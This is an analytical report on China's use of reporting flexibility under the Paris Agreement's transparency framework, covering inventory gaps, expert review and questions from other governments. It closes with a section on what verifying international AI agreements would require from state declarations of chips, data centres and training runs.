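| Third national communication | 2019 | 2010 | 9 |
| Second biennial update report | 2019 | 2014 | 5 |
| Fourth national communication | 2023 | 2017 | 6 |
| Third biennial update report | 2023 | 2018 | 5 |
| First biennial transparency report | 2024 | 2005, 2020 and 2021 | 3 |

The slides also list a fourth update report, with a 2020 inventory and a submission date of 2020. The table leaves it out because the transparency report's foreword counts only three update reports, and no country could have finished a 2020 inventory that same year.

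Before 2024, the gap was never shorter than five years, so none of China's earlier reports would have met even the relaxed rule, which allows three. The limit on the relief appears to have had an effect, because China then used the full three years allowed, two fewer than its previous shortest gap. China also reported more regularly than before. A two-year cycle starting in 2014 would have produced five update reports by the end of 2022, but China had filed only two.

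China also improved its methods. It moved to the 2006 inventory guidelines, adopted a more detailed model for aviation, and added sources such as the methane that coal from surface mines releases after mining. It recalculated its 2005 emissions the same way. Excluding land use, the total for that year rose from about 7,980 to 8,360 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent because of new sources, revised data and updated factors for converting other gases into that unit.

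That revision shows why the older inventories do not fill the gap between 2005 and 2020. China had already published figures for 2010, 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2018 but did not recalculate them for the new report, so a reader who compared them with the new figures could mistake a change of method for a change in emissions. Still, the older inventories weaken a simple claim that the data are unavailable. China had enough information to produce an inventory for each of those five years but lacked a consistent series.

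### Answers to other governments in 2026

Other countries questioned China about these gaps in April 2026, before its session of multilateral consideration. UNFCCC's *Facilitative, Multilateral Consideration of Progress* (2026) compiles the questions and China's written answers.

Japan asked China which sectors or statistics prevented it from reporting emissions from two years before submission. China replied that it has a vast territory and a huge number of sources, that different statistics follow different production cycles, and that collection, quality control, peer review and approval by government bodies all take time. It did not identify a sector or set of statistics as the main obstacle. When the European Union asked what had prevented China from reporting emissions for 2022, China gave the same explanation. In both answers, China cited a work plan for transparency reporting that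 it issued in 2025, which clarifies who does what and should make compiling the inventory more efficient.

China gave a more specific answer when South Korea asked about the missing years since 1990. China said it has no consistent annual datasets covering all five sectors over the whole period, and that the land-use sector needs records going back further than the others. It will build up the series from 2020 and "explore the possibility" of developing data for the years since 1990, but it did not commit to reporting them.

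When New Zealand asked about emissions projections, China answered that it had not made enough progress to include them in its second report. It told the European Union that it lacked long time series and still had to develop methods and scenarios and decide which departments would do the work. The claims are therefore connected, because projections are harder to produce without a longer emissions series.

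China's second report is due in 2026. If China files on time and again uses the flexibility on the latest year, it must still include inventories for every year from 2020 to 2023, so other governments should be able to see at least four consecutive years.

In June 2026, a Chinese official presented the first report to other governments. The slides, *Facilitative Multilateral Consideration of Progress* (Chen, 2026), give emission totals for only three years, 2005, 2020 and 2021, and do not mention the flexibilities that explain why. They do include wind and solar capacity at the end of 2025. A government comparing the growth of clean energy with its effect on total emissions therefore had capacity figures less than six months old but emission figures more than four years old.

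### The case for limited capacity

Some of the gaps in China's statistics are real. China explains that it has not released provincial figures for coal production from underground and surface mines since 2015, so its experts could no longer add up methane emissions region by region. For 2020 and 2021, they instead multiplied national underground production by an average emission factor from 2014. Underground coal mines were China's fifth-largest emissions source in 2021, so an outdated factor matters. The experts had a similar problem with ferroalloys, metals used in steelmaking, and divided recent output using proportions from 2016.

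These examples support the claim that the inventory teams lacked data, but not necessarily that the state was unable to collect it. Officials once published the coal figures but later stopped, and the report does not explain whether they also stopped collecting them.

Coordination is another difficulty. According to Gao and colleagues, 32 ministries and departments contributed to the first report. In reply to the United Kingdom, China wrote that information on the foreign climate finance it receives is scattered across many ministries and provinces, and that the reporting team had to check projects one by one. It told South Korea that the new system requires more detailed and frequent reports than the old one and reviews them more strictly. This is a fair description of the change.

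China also does not yet compile its inventory as a regular activity, though its improvement plan aims to change that. The environment ministry used international grants to set up a project office, which uses open bidding to select the institutes that compile the inventory. China applied for the grant for its first transparency report in 2020 and began work in 2022.

The grants came from the Global Environment Facility, a fund that pays for environmental projects in developing countries. It provided about $6.5 million for three projects on climate reporting, of which $250,000 went towards preparing the first transparency report. China estimates that a high-quality report would cost more than $2 million, including $800,000 for the inventory. It would also like to spend about $18 million a year on measuring emission factors.

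These sums are small for the Chinese government. By its own account, it spent about 3 trillion yuan on climate-related purposes from 2020 to 2022, or 1 trillion a year. At the exchange rate it uses for 2022 incomes, $18 million is about 120 million yuan, roughly 0.01% of that annual spending. China notes that its income per person is about a quarter of the average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. That may be a reason for others to share the cost, but it does not show that China cannot afford better measurements. Money is also of limited use for improving estimates of past emissions, because nobody can now measure what a factory emitted in 1993.

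### The case against it

Gao and colleagues record that more than 300 experts drafted or checked the report and held over 100 meetings. The involvement of 32 ministries made coordination harder, but a state that can bring them together to produce a report of this length has considerable administrative capacity.

China also has data systems that many developing countries lack. Its national carbon market covers 2,257 large emitters that together emit about 5.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, more than two-fifths of the national total in 2021. The market requires monitoring, reporting and verification, and the inventory teams have begun to use its plant-level measurements. UNFCCC's compilation shows that China, in an answer to Canada, described an annual survey of companies that produce fluorinated gases. Nitrogen trifluoride is a fluorinated gas, so the survey makes the claim that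 no basic statistics exist less convincing. It does not refute the claim, because China did not say whether the survey includes this gas, and production figures alone do not show how much escapes into the air.

The strength of China's clean-energy industry is weaker evidence of its capacity to report. China reports that its manufacturers supply 70% of the world market for solar components, wind turbines and other key parts. This shows that the country has engineers and capital, but the test in the rulebook is whether it has the capacity to meet a particular reporting requirement. A country that makes solar panels may still lack records of its land use in the 1980s. Strength in one technology also doesn't automatically improve how the inventory is compiled. China told Canada that it had not yet used artificial intelligence for that work.

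The same report, published in December 2024, also gives wind and solar capacity for October 2024, the shares of coal, oil and gas in energy consumption for 2023, and total energy consumption for 2022. Energy causes about 77% of China's emissions, excluding land use, so at least some of the most important statistics for 2022 existed when China filed. These totals are not detailed enough for a full inventory, and data on farming, forests or waste may take longer. But because the totals were available, it was reasonable for Japan to ask which statistics were late, and China's general answer was unsatisfactory.

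China's claims are therefore not equally credible. The claim about the series from 1990 is the most credible, because usable records may never have existed. It is less persuasive for recent years, when China already produced inventories that it could try to recalculate. The statistics are probably late because of a real coordination problem, but a government with China's resources should be able to reduce it within a few years.

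The missing quality-control plan is the hardest gap to attribute to limited capacity. China cited no constraint, and its experts already carried out the checks, so it only had to write down the procedure and put an agency in charge. The missing projections are easier to attribute to capacity, but not entirely. A good model takes time to build and needs long data series, but the rulebook lets a developing country submit simpler projections that end with its target period. The UNFCCC's compilation shows that China was willing to rely on estimates from universities and research institutes for its financial needs up to 2030. China has not explained why it could not publish a rough emissions projection from similar sources while its official model was unfinished.

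## What reviewers and other countries can do about a claim

China filed its first biennial transparency report in December 2024. Seven experts reviewed it in September 2025, other governments sent written questions in April 2026, and a Chinese official answered questions about it at a UN climate meeting on 13 June 2026. Paragraph 6 of the rulebook bars the experts from judging whether China needed flexibility, but not from checking how China made its claim. It also does not limit what other governments may ask.

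### What the expert team may find

A team reviewing a country's biennial transparency report (BTR) issues a recommendation when the country has missed a binding requirement and an encouragement when it has missed a non-binding provision, but neither carries a penalty. UNFCCC's *Review Guidance for BTR Reviews* (2026) explains how teams should apply these two findings to a country that uses flexibility.

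Some reliefs lower a requirement but keep it binding, so the team checks the report against the lower requirement. For example, a country that uses the relief on the latest inventory year may end its inventory three years before submission, and the team should not even encourage it to do better. If the inventory ends four years before, the team should recommend that the country correct this. Other reliefs, such as the one for emissions projections, turn a duty into an encouragement. If a country using such a relief leaves the information out, the team can only encourage the country to report it.

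The team also checks that the country has stated the provision, the constraint and the time frame, as paragraph 6 requires. If any of these is missing or unclear, the guidance calls for a recommendation. Reviewers can therefore object if a country gives no reason, but they cannot dispute the merits of the reason it gives.

When a country uses flexibility on a provision, the review team should not ask for a change "in the next submission". If the flexibility removes a duty, the team may encourage the country to report by the date the country itself has estimated. Lead reviewers should also learn about a developing country's capabilities before the review week and concentrate on the most important issues, so that the review does not overburden it. Reviewers consider capacity when they decide how much to ask of a country, but not when they look at its claim.

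### China's review

The team that reviewed China had experts from Russia, Norway, Japan, El Salvador, Brazil, Cuba and Türkiye, according to Gao and colleagues. The Russian and Brazilian experts led it. The team began sending questions on 20 August 2025, asked more than 80 in all, and held its review week from 15 to 19 September.

Some questions were about information that the rulebook requires but China's report lacked. Others were about methods, data sources and the codes that a country enters in place of a figure, such as "NE" for "not estimated". China's experts searched their records for the missing information, supplied links and agreed with the reviewers on which codes to use. According to the slides, most of the gaps arose because a provision did not apply to China or because the methods or data were not ready. The authors conclude that China should explain such gaps in future instead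 of "skipping" them. This conclusion is useful, but other governments will see the explanations only if the review report or China's next report includes them.

China had chosen a centralised review, so the experts questioned officials remotely. On a country visit, experts can meet the people who compiled the statistics, ask to see the underlying records and clear up misunderstandings quickly. A visit would probably have given the team a better idea of why China's data arrive late, but the team still could not have judged China's capacity, which reviewers are barred from doing on visits too.

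China was one of the few countries that chose a review without a visit in the first round. Jean (2026), in *TER implementation and outlook*, a presentation for the UNFCCC secretariat, counts about 40 visits among the 47 reviews of 2025. Most reviews of second reports will be centralised or done from the experts' own desks, with visits only in some cases, such as when a country asks for one.

China did not have to justify this choice. In May 2026, the lead reviewers agreed that a country need not explain a constraint or estimate a time frame when it uses the reliefs that govern how the review takes place (UNFCCC, *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports*, 2026). The review report only records their use in its introduction.

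Gao and colleagues describe the report on China's review as under preparation, and no published version is known. Long waits also occurred under the old system. UNFCCC's *Technical analysis of the second biennial update report of China* (2020) appeared on 14 July 2020, more than a year after China filed the update report on 25 June 2019.

The guidance nonetheless indicates which findings to expect. The following table applies it to China's main claims.

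| What China reported | Finding that the guidance calls for |
|---|---|
| A latest inventory year of 2021, three years before submission | None |
| Inventories for 2005, 2020 and 2021 only | None |
| Six gases instead of seven | None |
| No written quality-control plan | Encouragement to draw one up |
| No emissions projections | Encouragement to report them |
| "Not involved" as the reason for the quality-control reliefs | Recommendation to explain the constraint |
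| No dates for improving the inventory | Recommendation to estimate time frames |

The team could also make a recommendation about any source above the insignificance threshold that China omitted without listing it in its flexibility table. But the team probably won't comment on the three reliefs that remove the most information from the inventory. China could satisfy the last recommendation in the table by writing "by 2040".

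### Questions from other governments

Other governments can ask a country questions that the reviewers cannot. The UNFCCC compilation contains 19 written questions to China from Japan, New Zealand, Australia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Canada and the European Union. Five concern the missing years or projections, and in several the governments asked directly which constraints China faced. China answered these questions without objecting that its capacity was its own affair. None of the 19 refers to a finding by the review team.

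The questions also brought out information missing from the report. The European Union, for example, asked why the inventory left out the transport and underground storage of captured carbon dioxide, although commercial storage had begun in China. China replied that its projects were still moving from the pilot stage to commercial operation and could not yet supply reliable statistics, and that it had not measured leaks from storage sites.

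The procedure provides no remedy for a poor answer. At the June session, Japan could repeat its question about late statistics, but it could neither require China to name the dataset responsible nor have the answer declared inadequate.

The time available for each country is also shrinking. According to UNFCCC's *Webinar on the progress of ETF implementation under the Paris Agreement* (2026), three countries went through the procedure in June 2025 and nine that November. UN Climate Change (2026) reported that the total had reached 49 by July 2026, so China must have shared the June 2026 session with about 37 countries. The secretariat planned to keep the formal session for policy questions and move technical matters to informal discussions. Gaps in an inventory are mostly technical matters, so governments may increasingly discuss them off the record.

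### The compliance committee

Recommendations can eventually reach the compliance committee set up by Article 15. The committee may consider overdue reports, as well as "significant and persistent inconsistencies" between what a country reports and what the rulebook requires. Under the rules that governments adopted in Katowice, it needs the country's consent to take up a case about inconsistencies.

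In May 2026 the committee was still working out what counts as significant and persistent. According to the UNFCCC conclusions, the committee's two co-chairs attended the lead reviewers' meeting, and the lead reviewers saw themselves as having a "critical role" in helping the committee find criteria. The committee will draw on the recommendations in published review reports.

If a country uses a relief within its limits, reviewers make no recommendation, so the committee has nothing to consider, however doubtful the claim of weak capacity. Reviewers do make a recommendation when a country leaves out time frames. If China left them out of its second report as well, a reviewer could fairly call the omission persistent. But the team may not ask for the time frames "in the next submission", so China could reply that it had missed no deadline. The committee could then offer help or advice, but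 only if China agreed to talk to it.

### Estimates that need no permission

Governments and researchers can also work out a country's emissions for themselves. The simplest method is to apply emission factors to energy statistics, as the country's own inventory team does. Anyone can use it to produce a rough series for China's energy emissions between 2005 and 2020, years that China's inventory skips. The method works less well for farming, land use or industrial gases.

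Analysts can also start from carbon intensity, the amount of carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output. If the economy grows by a share *g* while carbon intensity falls by a share *r*, then

change in emissions = (1 + *g*) × (1 − *r*) − 1

Suppose the economy grows by 25% over five years and carbon intensity falls by 12%. Emissions then rise by 10%. If the government later announces that intensity fell by 16%, the same calculation gives a rise of only 5%. A small revision to intensity can halve the calculated growth in emissions.

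Something similar happened in China in 2026. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a research organisation, calculated that China's earlier intensity figures implied a 14% rise in carbon dioxide emissions from 2020 to 2025, while the figures in its new five-year plan implied a 7% rise. Howe (2026) reported for Reuters, in *China's New Carbon Metrics 'Erased Half' Of Emissions Growth*, that the difference is about 700 million tonnes a year, as much as Germany or South Korea emits. This is also more than twenty times China's whole allowance for insignificant sources.

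Canada had already asked China about its method for calculating carbon intensity. China replied, in the UNFCCC compilation, that it now counts carbon from several industrial processes, such as the production of ammonia, methanol and some metals, as well as carbon from energy. The old and new figures therefore cover different emissions. China did not estimate how much this changed the result, so its answer does not establish whether the wider coverage accounts for the revision.

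Both methods still rely on statistics the Chinese government publishes. They can expose an inconsistency between two official figures, but if the coal data are wrong, the estimate will be wrong too. Atmospheric measurements avoid this problem. Researchers measure the concentration of a gas at ground stations or from satellites, and use a model of the winds to find the pattern of emissions that best explains the readings. This is called inversion, because researchers work backwards from the air to the source.

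Canada asked whether China uses such measurements. China answered that it already uses satellite detection of fires to estimate emissions from burning straw. Its inventory team had compared its figures with inversion results from the scientific literature during internal checks. The team found that the inversions "still have significant uncertainties" and vary more from year to year than its own calculations, so China does not yet use them to verify the inventory.

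This is a reasonable objection to using inversions for fine corrections. Forests, soils and oceans absorb and release carbon dioxide in amounts that vary with the weather and are hard to separate from power station emissions. The greater variation alone does not prove that inversions are less accurate, because annual statistics can also smooth over real changes. A noisy method can still reveal a large error that lasts for years. Inversions are also better suited to gases with almost no natural sources, such as nitrogen trifluoride, the gas that China left out for lack of statistics.

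### How many countries use flexibility

Other developing countries also use flexibility, but China uses an unusually large amount of it. UNFCCC's *Biennial transparency reports and national inventory reports* (2025) covers reports filed by 15 April 2025, including those of 66 developing countries. Of these, 47 used at least one of the twelve reliefs that affect a report's content, and China used eight.

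Figures for individual provisions are less complete. Moosmann (2025), in *A First Look at Biennial Transparency Reports Under the Paris Agreement*, found that 17 of the developing countries that reported by the first deadline, about three in ten, had used the relief on projections. In a webinar, the UNFCCC secretariat examined seven published review reports and listed reliefs for the gases, the time series, the latest inventory year, the effects of climate policies, and the period and detail of projections. Seven reports are too few to establish which relief is used most often.

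A country's wealth does not seem to determine whether it reports in full. The UNFCCC synthesis lists the countries whose first reports contained projections. Singapore and Israel are on the list, but so are Ghana and the Philippines, which are much poorer than China. Saudi Arabia filed a report but is not on the list, and neither are Brazil and Mexico. A country may have left out its projections without claiming flexibility, so the list does not show which countries claimed it. But it does weaken the idea that middle-income states lack the means to make projections.

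Belarus and Türkiye are both on the 1992 convention's list of developed countries, but Moosmann notes that both stated in their reports that they consider themselves developing countries under the Paris Agreement. Türkiye included projections anyway.

### Whether temporary relief becomes permanent

Critics fear that countries will keep claiming flexibility indefinitely if nobody may review their claims. The first reports give some support to this fear. According to the UNFCCC synthesis, countries gave no time frame for improvement in nearly half of the cases where they used flexibility, although the rulebook requires one. China was one of many countries that omitted it.

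The countries that gave a time frame were mostly optimistic, most often naming 2025 or their second report. Most countries that had not calculated uncertainties, or had started their inventories later than 1990, aimed to improve in time for the second report. Many of those that left out gases aimed to add them by 2028. The second reports are due on 31 December 2026, so other governments will soon be able to compare what countries deliver with these estimates, except for countries that gave no date.

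China's position is becoming harder to explain, because a government that teaches other countries to prepare climate reports should be able to put dates on its own improvements. In July 2026 it hosted a workshop in Wuhu, under a partnership with the UNFCCC secretariat, that trained 27 experts from 24 developing countries in climate reporting, including the use of flexibility. UN Climate Change reported that a Chinese official said there that the country had trained more than 10,000 experts from developing countries, though that figure covers climate training in general.

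Defenders reply that flexibility brought all the large emitters into one system, where practice improves their reports. They have a fair case on participation. By July 2026, 134 countries had filed, and the secretariat could base its analysis of emission trends on countries that produced 69% of global emissions in 2021. But "all" is too strong, because India, one of the largest emitters, had submitted nothing by April 2025, when 109 Parties had. The United States had filed, but gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave the Agreement.

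The evidence that practice improves reporting is encouraging but hard to interpret. China's data became more up to date before its first report was reviewed, so the new reviews cannot explain that change. Judging by the lessons Gao and colleagues draw from the review, it seems to have improved China's explanations more than its data. If that pattern holds, countries will explain the gaps in their reports better but still leave many of them unfilled.

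### Transparency and ambition

Supporters of the transparency framework also expect it to make countries set and meet tougher targets. C2ES calls it a way to reinforce ambition, because governments that can see one another's progress have more reason to trust one another and do more themselves. This is plausible, but the first cycle offers little evidence either way.

The secretariat's synthesis found that 50 of the 79 Parties it assessed had made initial progress towards their 2030 targets. It could not isolate the effect of reporting, because all of them report and there is no comparable group that doesn't. In *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC*, Pingault and Martius (2025) developed a system for scoring those reports on data and governance. The scores measure how open a country has been, and would have to be compared with its later decisions to show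 whether openness changed anything.

The review and other governments' questions can have had little influence on China's 2035 targets. President Xi Jinping announced the targets on 24 September 2025, five days after the review week ended and more than six months before other governments put their questions. Japan then pointed out that China had already exceeded its 2030 target for wind and solar capacity, and asked whether China would raise that target. China replied that it had no plans to raise it and referred to its new target for 2035. The targets due in 2030 will be a better test of whether reviews influence targets, because governments will have had two full rounds of reports and reviews by then.

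### The rulebook review due by 2028

Governments could change how claims are treated when they review the rulebook. They have asked their technical advisory body to complete the first review by 2028 and to update the rules "as appropriate", but they set no start date. C2ES therefore treats the 2028 climate conference as the effective deadline. In March 2026 it suggested setting a start date and work plan at that November's conference. It is unconfirmed whether governments did so.

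C2ES's list of possible topics includes the arrangements for expert review and for questions from other governments, but not flexibility itself. Governments could still make some useful changes without reopening the dispute over who judges capacity. For instance, they could require every time frame to include a year and let each country choose which one.

If governments cannot agree in 2028, the present rules stay in force. They make such decisions by consensus, so any country content with paragraph 6 can block a change to it. The third reports are not due until the end of 2028, so negotiators will have to judge from the second reports whether countries are giving up their reliefs.

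## What AI verification needs from national declarations

Researchers can fill some of the gaps in China's emissions inventory from energy statistics or from measurements of the air. If a state left a training run out of its reports to other governments, outsiders would find it much harder to fill the gap. Most proposed methods for checking an AI agreement begin with a declaration by the state, which inspectors or instruments then test.

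*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divides verification into four questions for inspectors: did the declared work take place as described, did it follow the rules, did the declared chips do any other work, and does the state have chips that it did not declare? A state that wants to cheat will do so where the checks are weakest, so strong checks on declared work cannot make up for weak checks for undeclared chips.

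*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, an earlier survey by Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), lists ten methods and groups them by the cooperation they need. A state can use five of them on its own, including satellite images and customs data. Three are inspections, which need the other state's permission, and two rely on special features in the chips. The survey covers each method separately and gives an example of how a state might evade it. Researchers have since examined exactly what a state should declare, whether the methods leave gaps when combined, and how small a facility must be before each method fails.

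### Chips and their locations

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with detailed reporting duties. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The treaty's aim goes far beyond reporting, but any agreement that relies on counting chips would need similar information.

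Within 120 days of the treaty entering into force, each state would submit a register of every AI chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. States would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until the treaty's technical body certified its destruction.

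*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to check where chips are. Inspectors can visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Alternatively, each chip can report its location by exchanging signed messages with servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The signature depends on a secret key stored in the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

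If the count matches the register, inspectors know that the declared chips exist and can work out the most those chips could compute, but they still know nothing about chips elsewhere. To keep new chips from disappearing, inspectors would have to track them from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider this feasible because so few firms are involved. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. The first register would therefore matter most, because tracking new chips would not reveal old ones that a state had left out.

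Even a small omission can be serious. If a state with a million chips left 1% of them off the register, those 10,000 chips could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, assuming each has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and runs at 40% of it. That is 35 times the draft treaty's limit for a training run. If the register gave only a national total, inspectors would not know which sites to visit, and without serial numbers they could not tell whether they had seen the same chips at two sites. If the register was out of date, they could not distinguish a missing chip from one that its owner had recently moved.

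### Data centres above a given size

A state might also declare the buildings that house large clusters, with their layout and power capacity. Inspectors could then compare the plans with the building during construction to check for hidden rooms, a practice that Baker and colleagues borrow from nuclear safeguards. The draft treaty suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. A state with more sites than inspectors could monitor would have to move its chips into fewer buildings.

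Negotiators would have to decide how large a site must be before the duty applies. Baker and colleagues focus on clusters of thousands of chips, which would spare most universities and small companies. But Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could share one large training run, so a limit applied to each building separately might miss it. Baker and colleagues avoid this by treating chips under one owner's control as a single cluster, even if they are in different places.

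With a complete list of sites, other governments could tell which large buildings on a satellite image are declared data centres and which need explaining. If the list were partial, they would have to investigate many more buildings. If a state declared a site only after it opened, inspectors would miss the construction stage, when hidden rooms are easiest to see. And if the state gave a site's city but not its capacity, there would be no declared figure to check against the site's electricity use.

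### Training runs above a FLOP threshold

Under the draft treaty, a state would report any training run above 10²² FLOP before it began and supply the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that the drafters describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about three times the limit. Other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban runs only above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP.

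Inspectors can test the estimate against the chips assigned to the run. If a developer declares 5 × 10²³ FLOP on 10,000 chips at the speed assumed above, the run should take about 35 hours. If the chips are still busy after a week, the developer should explain why.

Inspectors can also repeat parts of the run. In a method called proof-of-learning, which *OVIG* (2026) summarises, the developer records which data went into each step and saves intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors choose some of the steps, run them again and compare the results. If a share *f* of the recorded steps is false and inspectors re-run *n* steps at random, then

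chance of picking at least one false step = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5% of the steps were false, re-running 60 steps would give inspectors about a 95% chance of including at least one false step. Inspectors must also recognise a false step when they repeat it, which is difficult because training systems built for speed do not reliably reproduce a result bit for bit. Baker and colleagues add that a developer might forge records of work that never took place, so inspectors would need further tests. Cryptographic proofs could establish which calculation ran without repeating it, but according to *OVIG* they remain costly and hard to use on large models.

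A successful check shows that the declared process produced the declared model. It cannot rule out that the developer also trained other models, because inspectors can only re-run recorded steps.

A late report is more damaging for a training run than for a chip count. Ten thousand chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three days, so a quarterly report could arrive after the owner had trained and copied the model. Inspectors could then audit the run but not stop it. A partial report might omit later training that makes an existing model more capable, for which the draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. A coarse figure could hide a violation, because a legal run of 4 × 10²³ FLOP and an illegal one of 2 × 10²⁴ would both be reported as 10²⁴ if rounded to the nearest power of ten.

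### What declared chips are doing

Most AI chips can either train models or run finished ones, so inspectors who have counted the chips still do not know how they are being used. Scher and Thiergart propose that data centres keep a log of their work, an approach called compute accounting. Inspectors would verify the logged work, then calculate whether the remaining chip-hours are enough for a prohibited training run.

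A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and at the speed assumed above each chip-hour yields about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. If inspectors can verify 6.8 million chip-hours, the other 400,000 would allow about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below a limit of 10²⁴. If they can verify only 6.2 million, the remaining million would be enough for a prohibited run. Larger sites need more accurate accounting. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take almost 10% of this data centre's monthly capacity, but only about 1% of the capacity of one with 100,000 chips, so inspectors there would have to account for about 99% of the chip-hours.

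Power meters are one of several instruments that could help check the log. They can show whether the chips ran harder or longer than the logged tasks required, though Baker and colleagues expect these measurements to leave a margin of error. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips running for months. Even 2,000 chips running for two months would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so power meters may be too imprecise to enforce a limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP.

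Network devices could give a fuller record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that stores a hash of all data entering or leaving a data centre. A hash is a short code calculated from the data, and it changes if the data change. If inspectors later asked about a particular day, the operator would have to show that the declared work matched the stored hashes. Hashes of traffic from an undeclared job would not match any declared work. The gateway is still a schematic design, and inspectors could install it only at sites they knew about.

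*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a check closer to the chip. A secure processor would issue a "receipt" for what data the chip processed and how. One unsolved problem is how to ensure that supposed training data do not contain the results of undeclared computation.

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a system in which states would install simple verification devices in their data centres and create another data centre that both sides had verified. Scher and Thiergart explain that a facility of this kind could re-run a sample of the logged work. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspecting side supplies and guards the chips, so it can trust the results. The inspected side controls everything that leaves the building, so its models and data stay secret.

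An incomplete log would leave more chip-hours unexplained. If the log contained only monthly summary figures, such as the share of time spent on training, inspectors would have no individual job to re-run. A late log would do less harm, as long as instruments had recorded the traffic at the time and the operator had kept the data needed to repeat the work.

### Model evaluations

A state might also declare what its models can do, for example by submitting results from tests for dangerous capabilities. Other states with access to the model could repeat the tests, but they would need to know that it was the same model the developer had trained or released. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. This environment could confirm that the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour,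 were the same in the test as in actual use. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential evaluations with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software.

Even an authentic test shows only how one model performed on one set of tasks. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work states that, as of 2026, AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. A low score may therefore mean the test was poor.

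If a state submitted test results after a model's release, users could already have access to a dangerous capability. Results for one version would reveal little about a stronger version that the state had not submitted. If the state reported only a "pass", without the questions and answers, other governments could not check how the developer had reached that result.

### Which methods are ready

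The simplest methods need permission more than new technology. The table separates them from methods that still need years of development.

| Method | Present state | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, chip counts and cameras | Possible almost at once | Access to the data centres |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Possible with little preparation | Evidence that they work against a determined state |
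| Satellite images and electricity data | Useful for large sites | A way to find small or concealed sites |
| Chips that report their location | Needs development | Better protection for the secret key |
| Power sensors and network devices | Needs development | Designs that both sides trust, large-scale production and better analysis |
| Jointly trusted facility | Not yet built | Agreement on who supplies, guards and operates it |
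| Security features built into AI chips | Early versions exist | Resistance to attacks by states, perhaps requiring new chips |

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near term, because inspectors with enough physical access can often make up for missing technology. The two views are compatible. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would at first have continuous access to the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. States could do this with present technology, but it would be a very heavy burden for an agreement that only required reporting.

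Estimates for the advanced hardware vary widely. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found expert opinions ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". In 2026 MIRI still described better tamper-proofing as something to develop, so states should not plan on having it soon.

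### What an omission removes

Most checks on training runs and chip use compare a declaration with an independent observation. Without the declaration, the observation is hard to interpret. A power meter can show that chips were busy, but inspectors need a list of tasks to judge whether the chips were busier than the declared work would explain. Inspectors also cannot re-run a step that nobody recorded or compare a hash with work that nobody declared, so each omission reduces what they can test.

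*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that inspectors review training code on monitored chips. It acknowledges that such reviews cannot rule out research in secret data centres, but argues that they would still be valuable because under most plausible agreements the monitored chips would include those in all the largest data centres. This is a fair defence, but it assumes that states have declared those data centres.

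A duty to declare every large cluster also makes violations easier to prove. If anyone finds an undeclared one, even by chance, the state has broken the agreement, whatever the chips were used for. If the agreement exempted some large clusters, other governments would also have to establish what the chips had computed, which is much harder than establishing that they exist.

Insiders are the main exception, because they can reveal a site or a training run that no government declared. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, excluding people such as those who build and maintain data centres. A secret project of that size would depend on many people keeping quiet. However, a government could use a smaller, vetted team, and developers may need fewer people as AI does more of the work.

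Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that the proposals focus more on controlling monitored chips than on finding hidden ones. But they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations come to require less computation.

### How far outside observation can go

Satellites can find large data centres without permission. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. Koopmanschap and Barten report that an image classifier by Joshua Clymer found every facility in its sample above 10 MW and none below it. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10 MW threshold comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find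 smaller sites.

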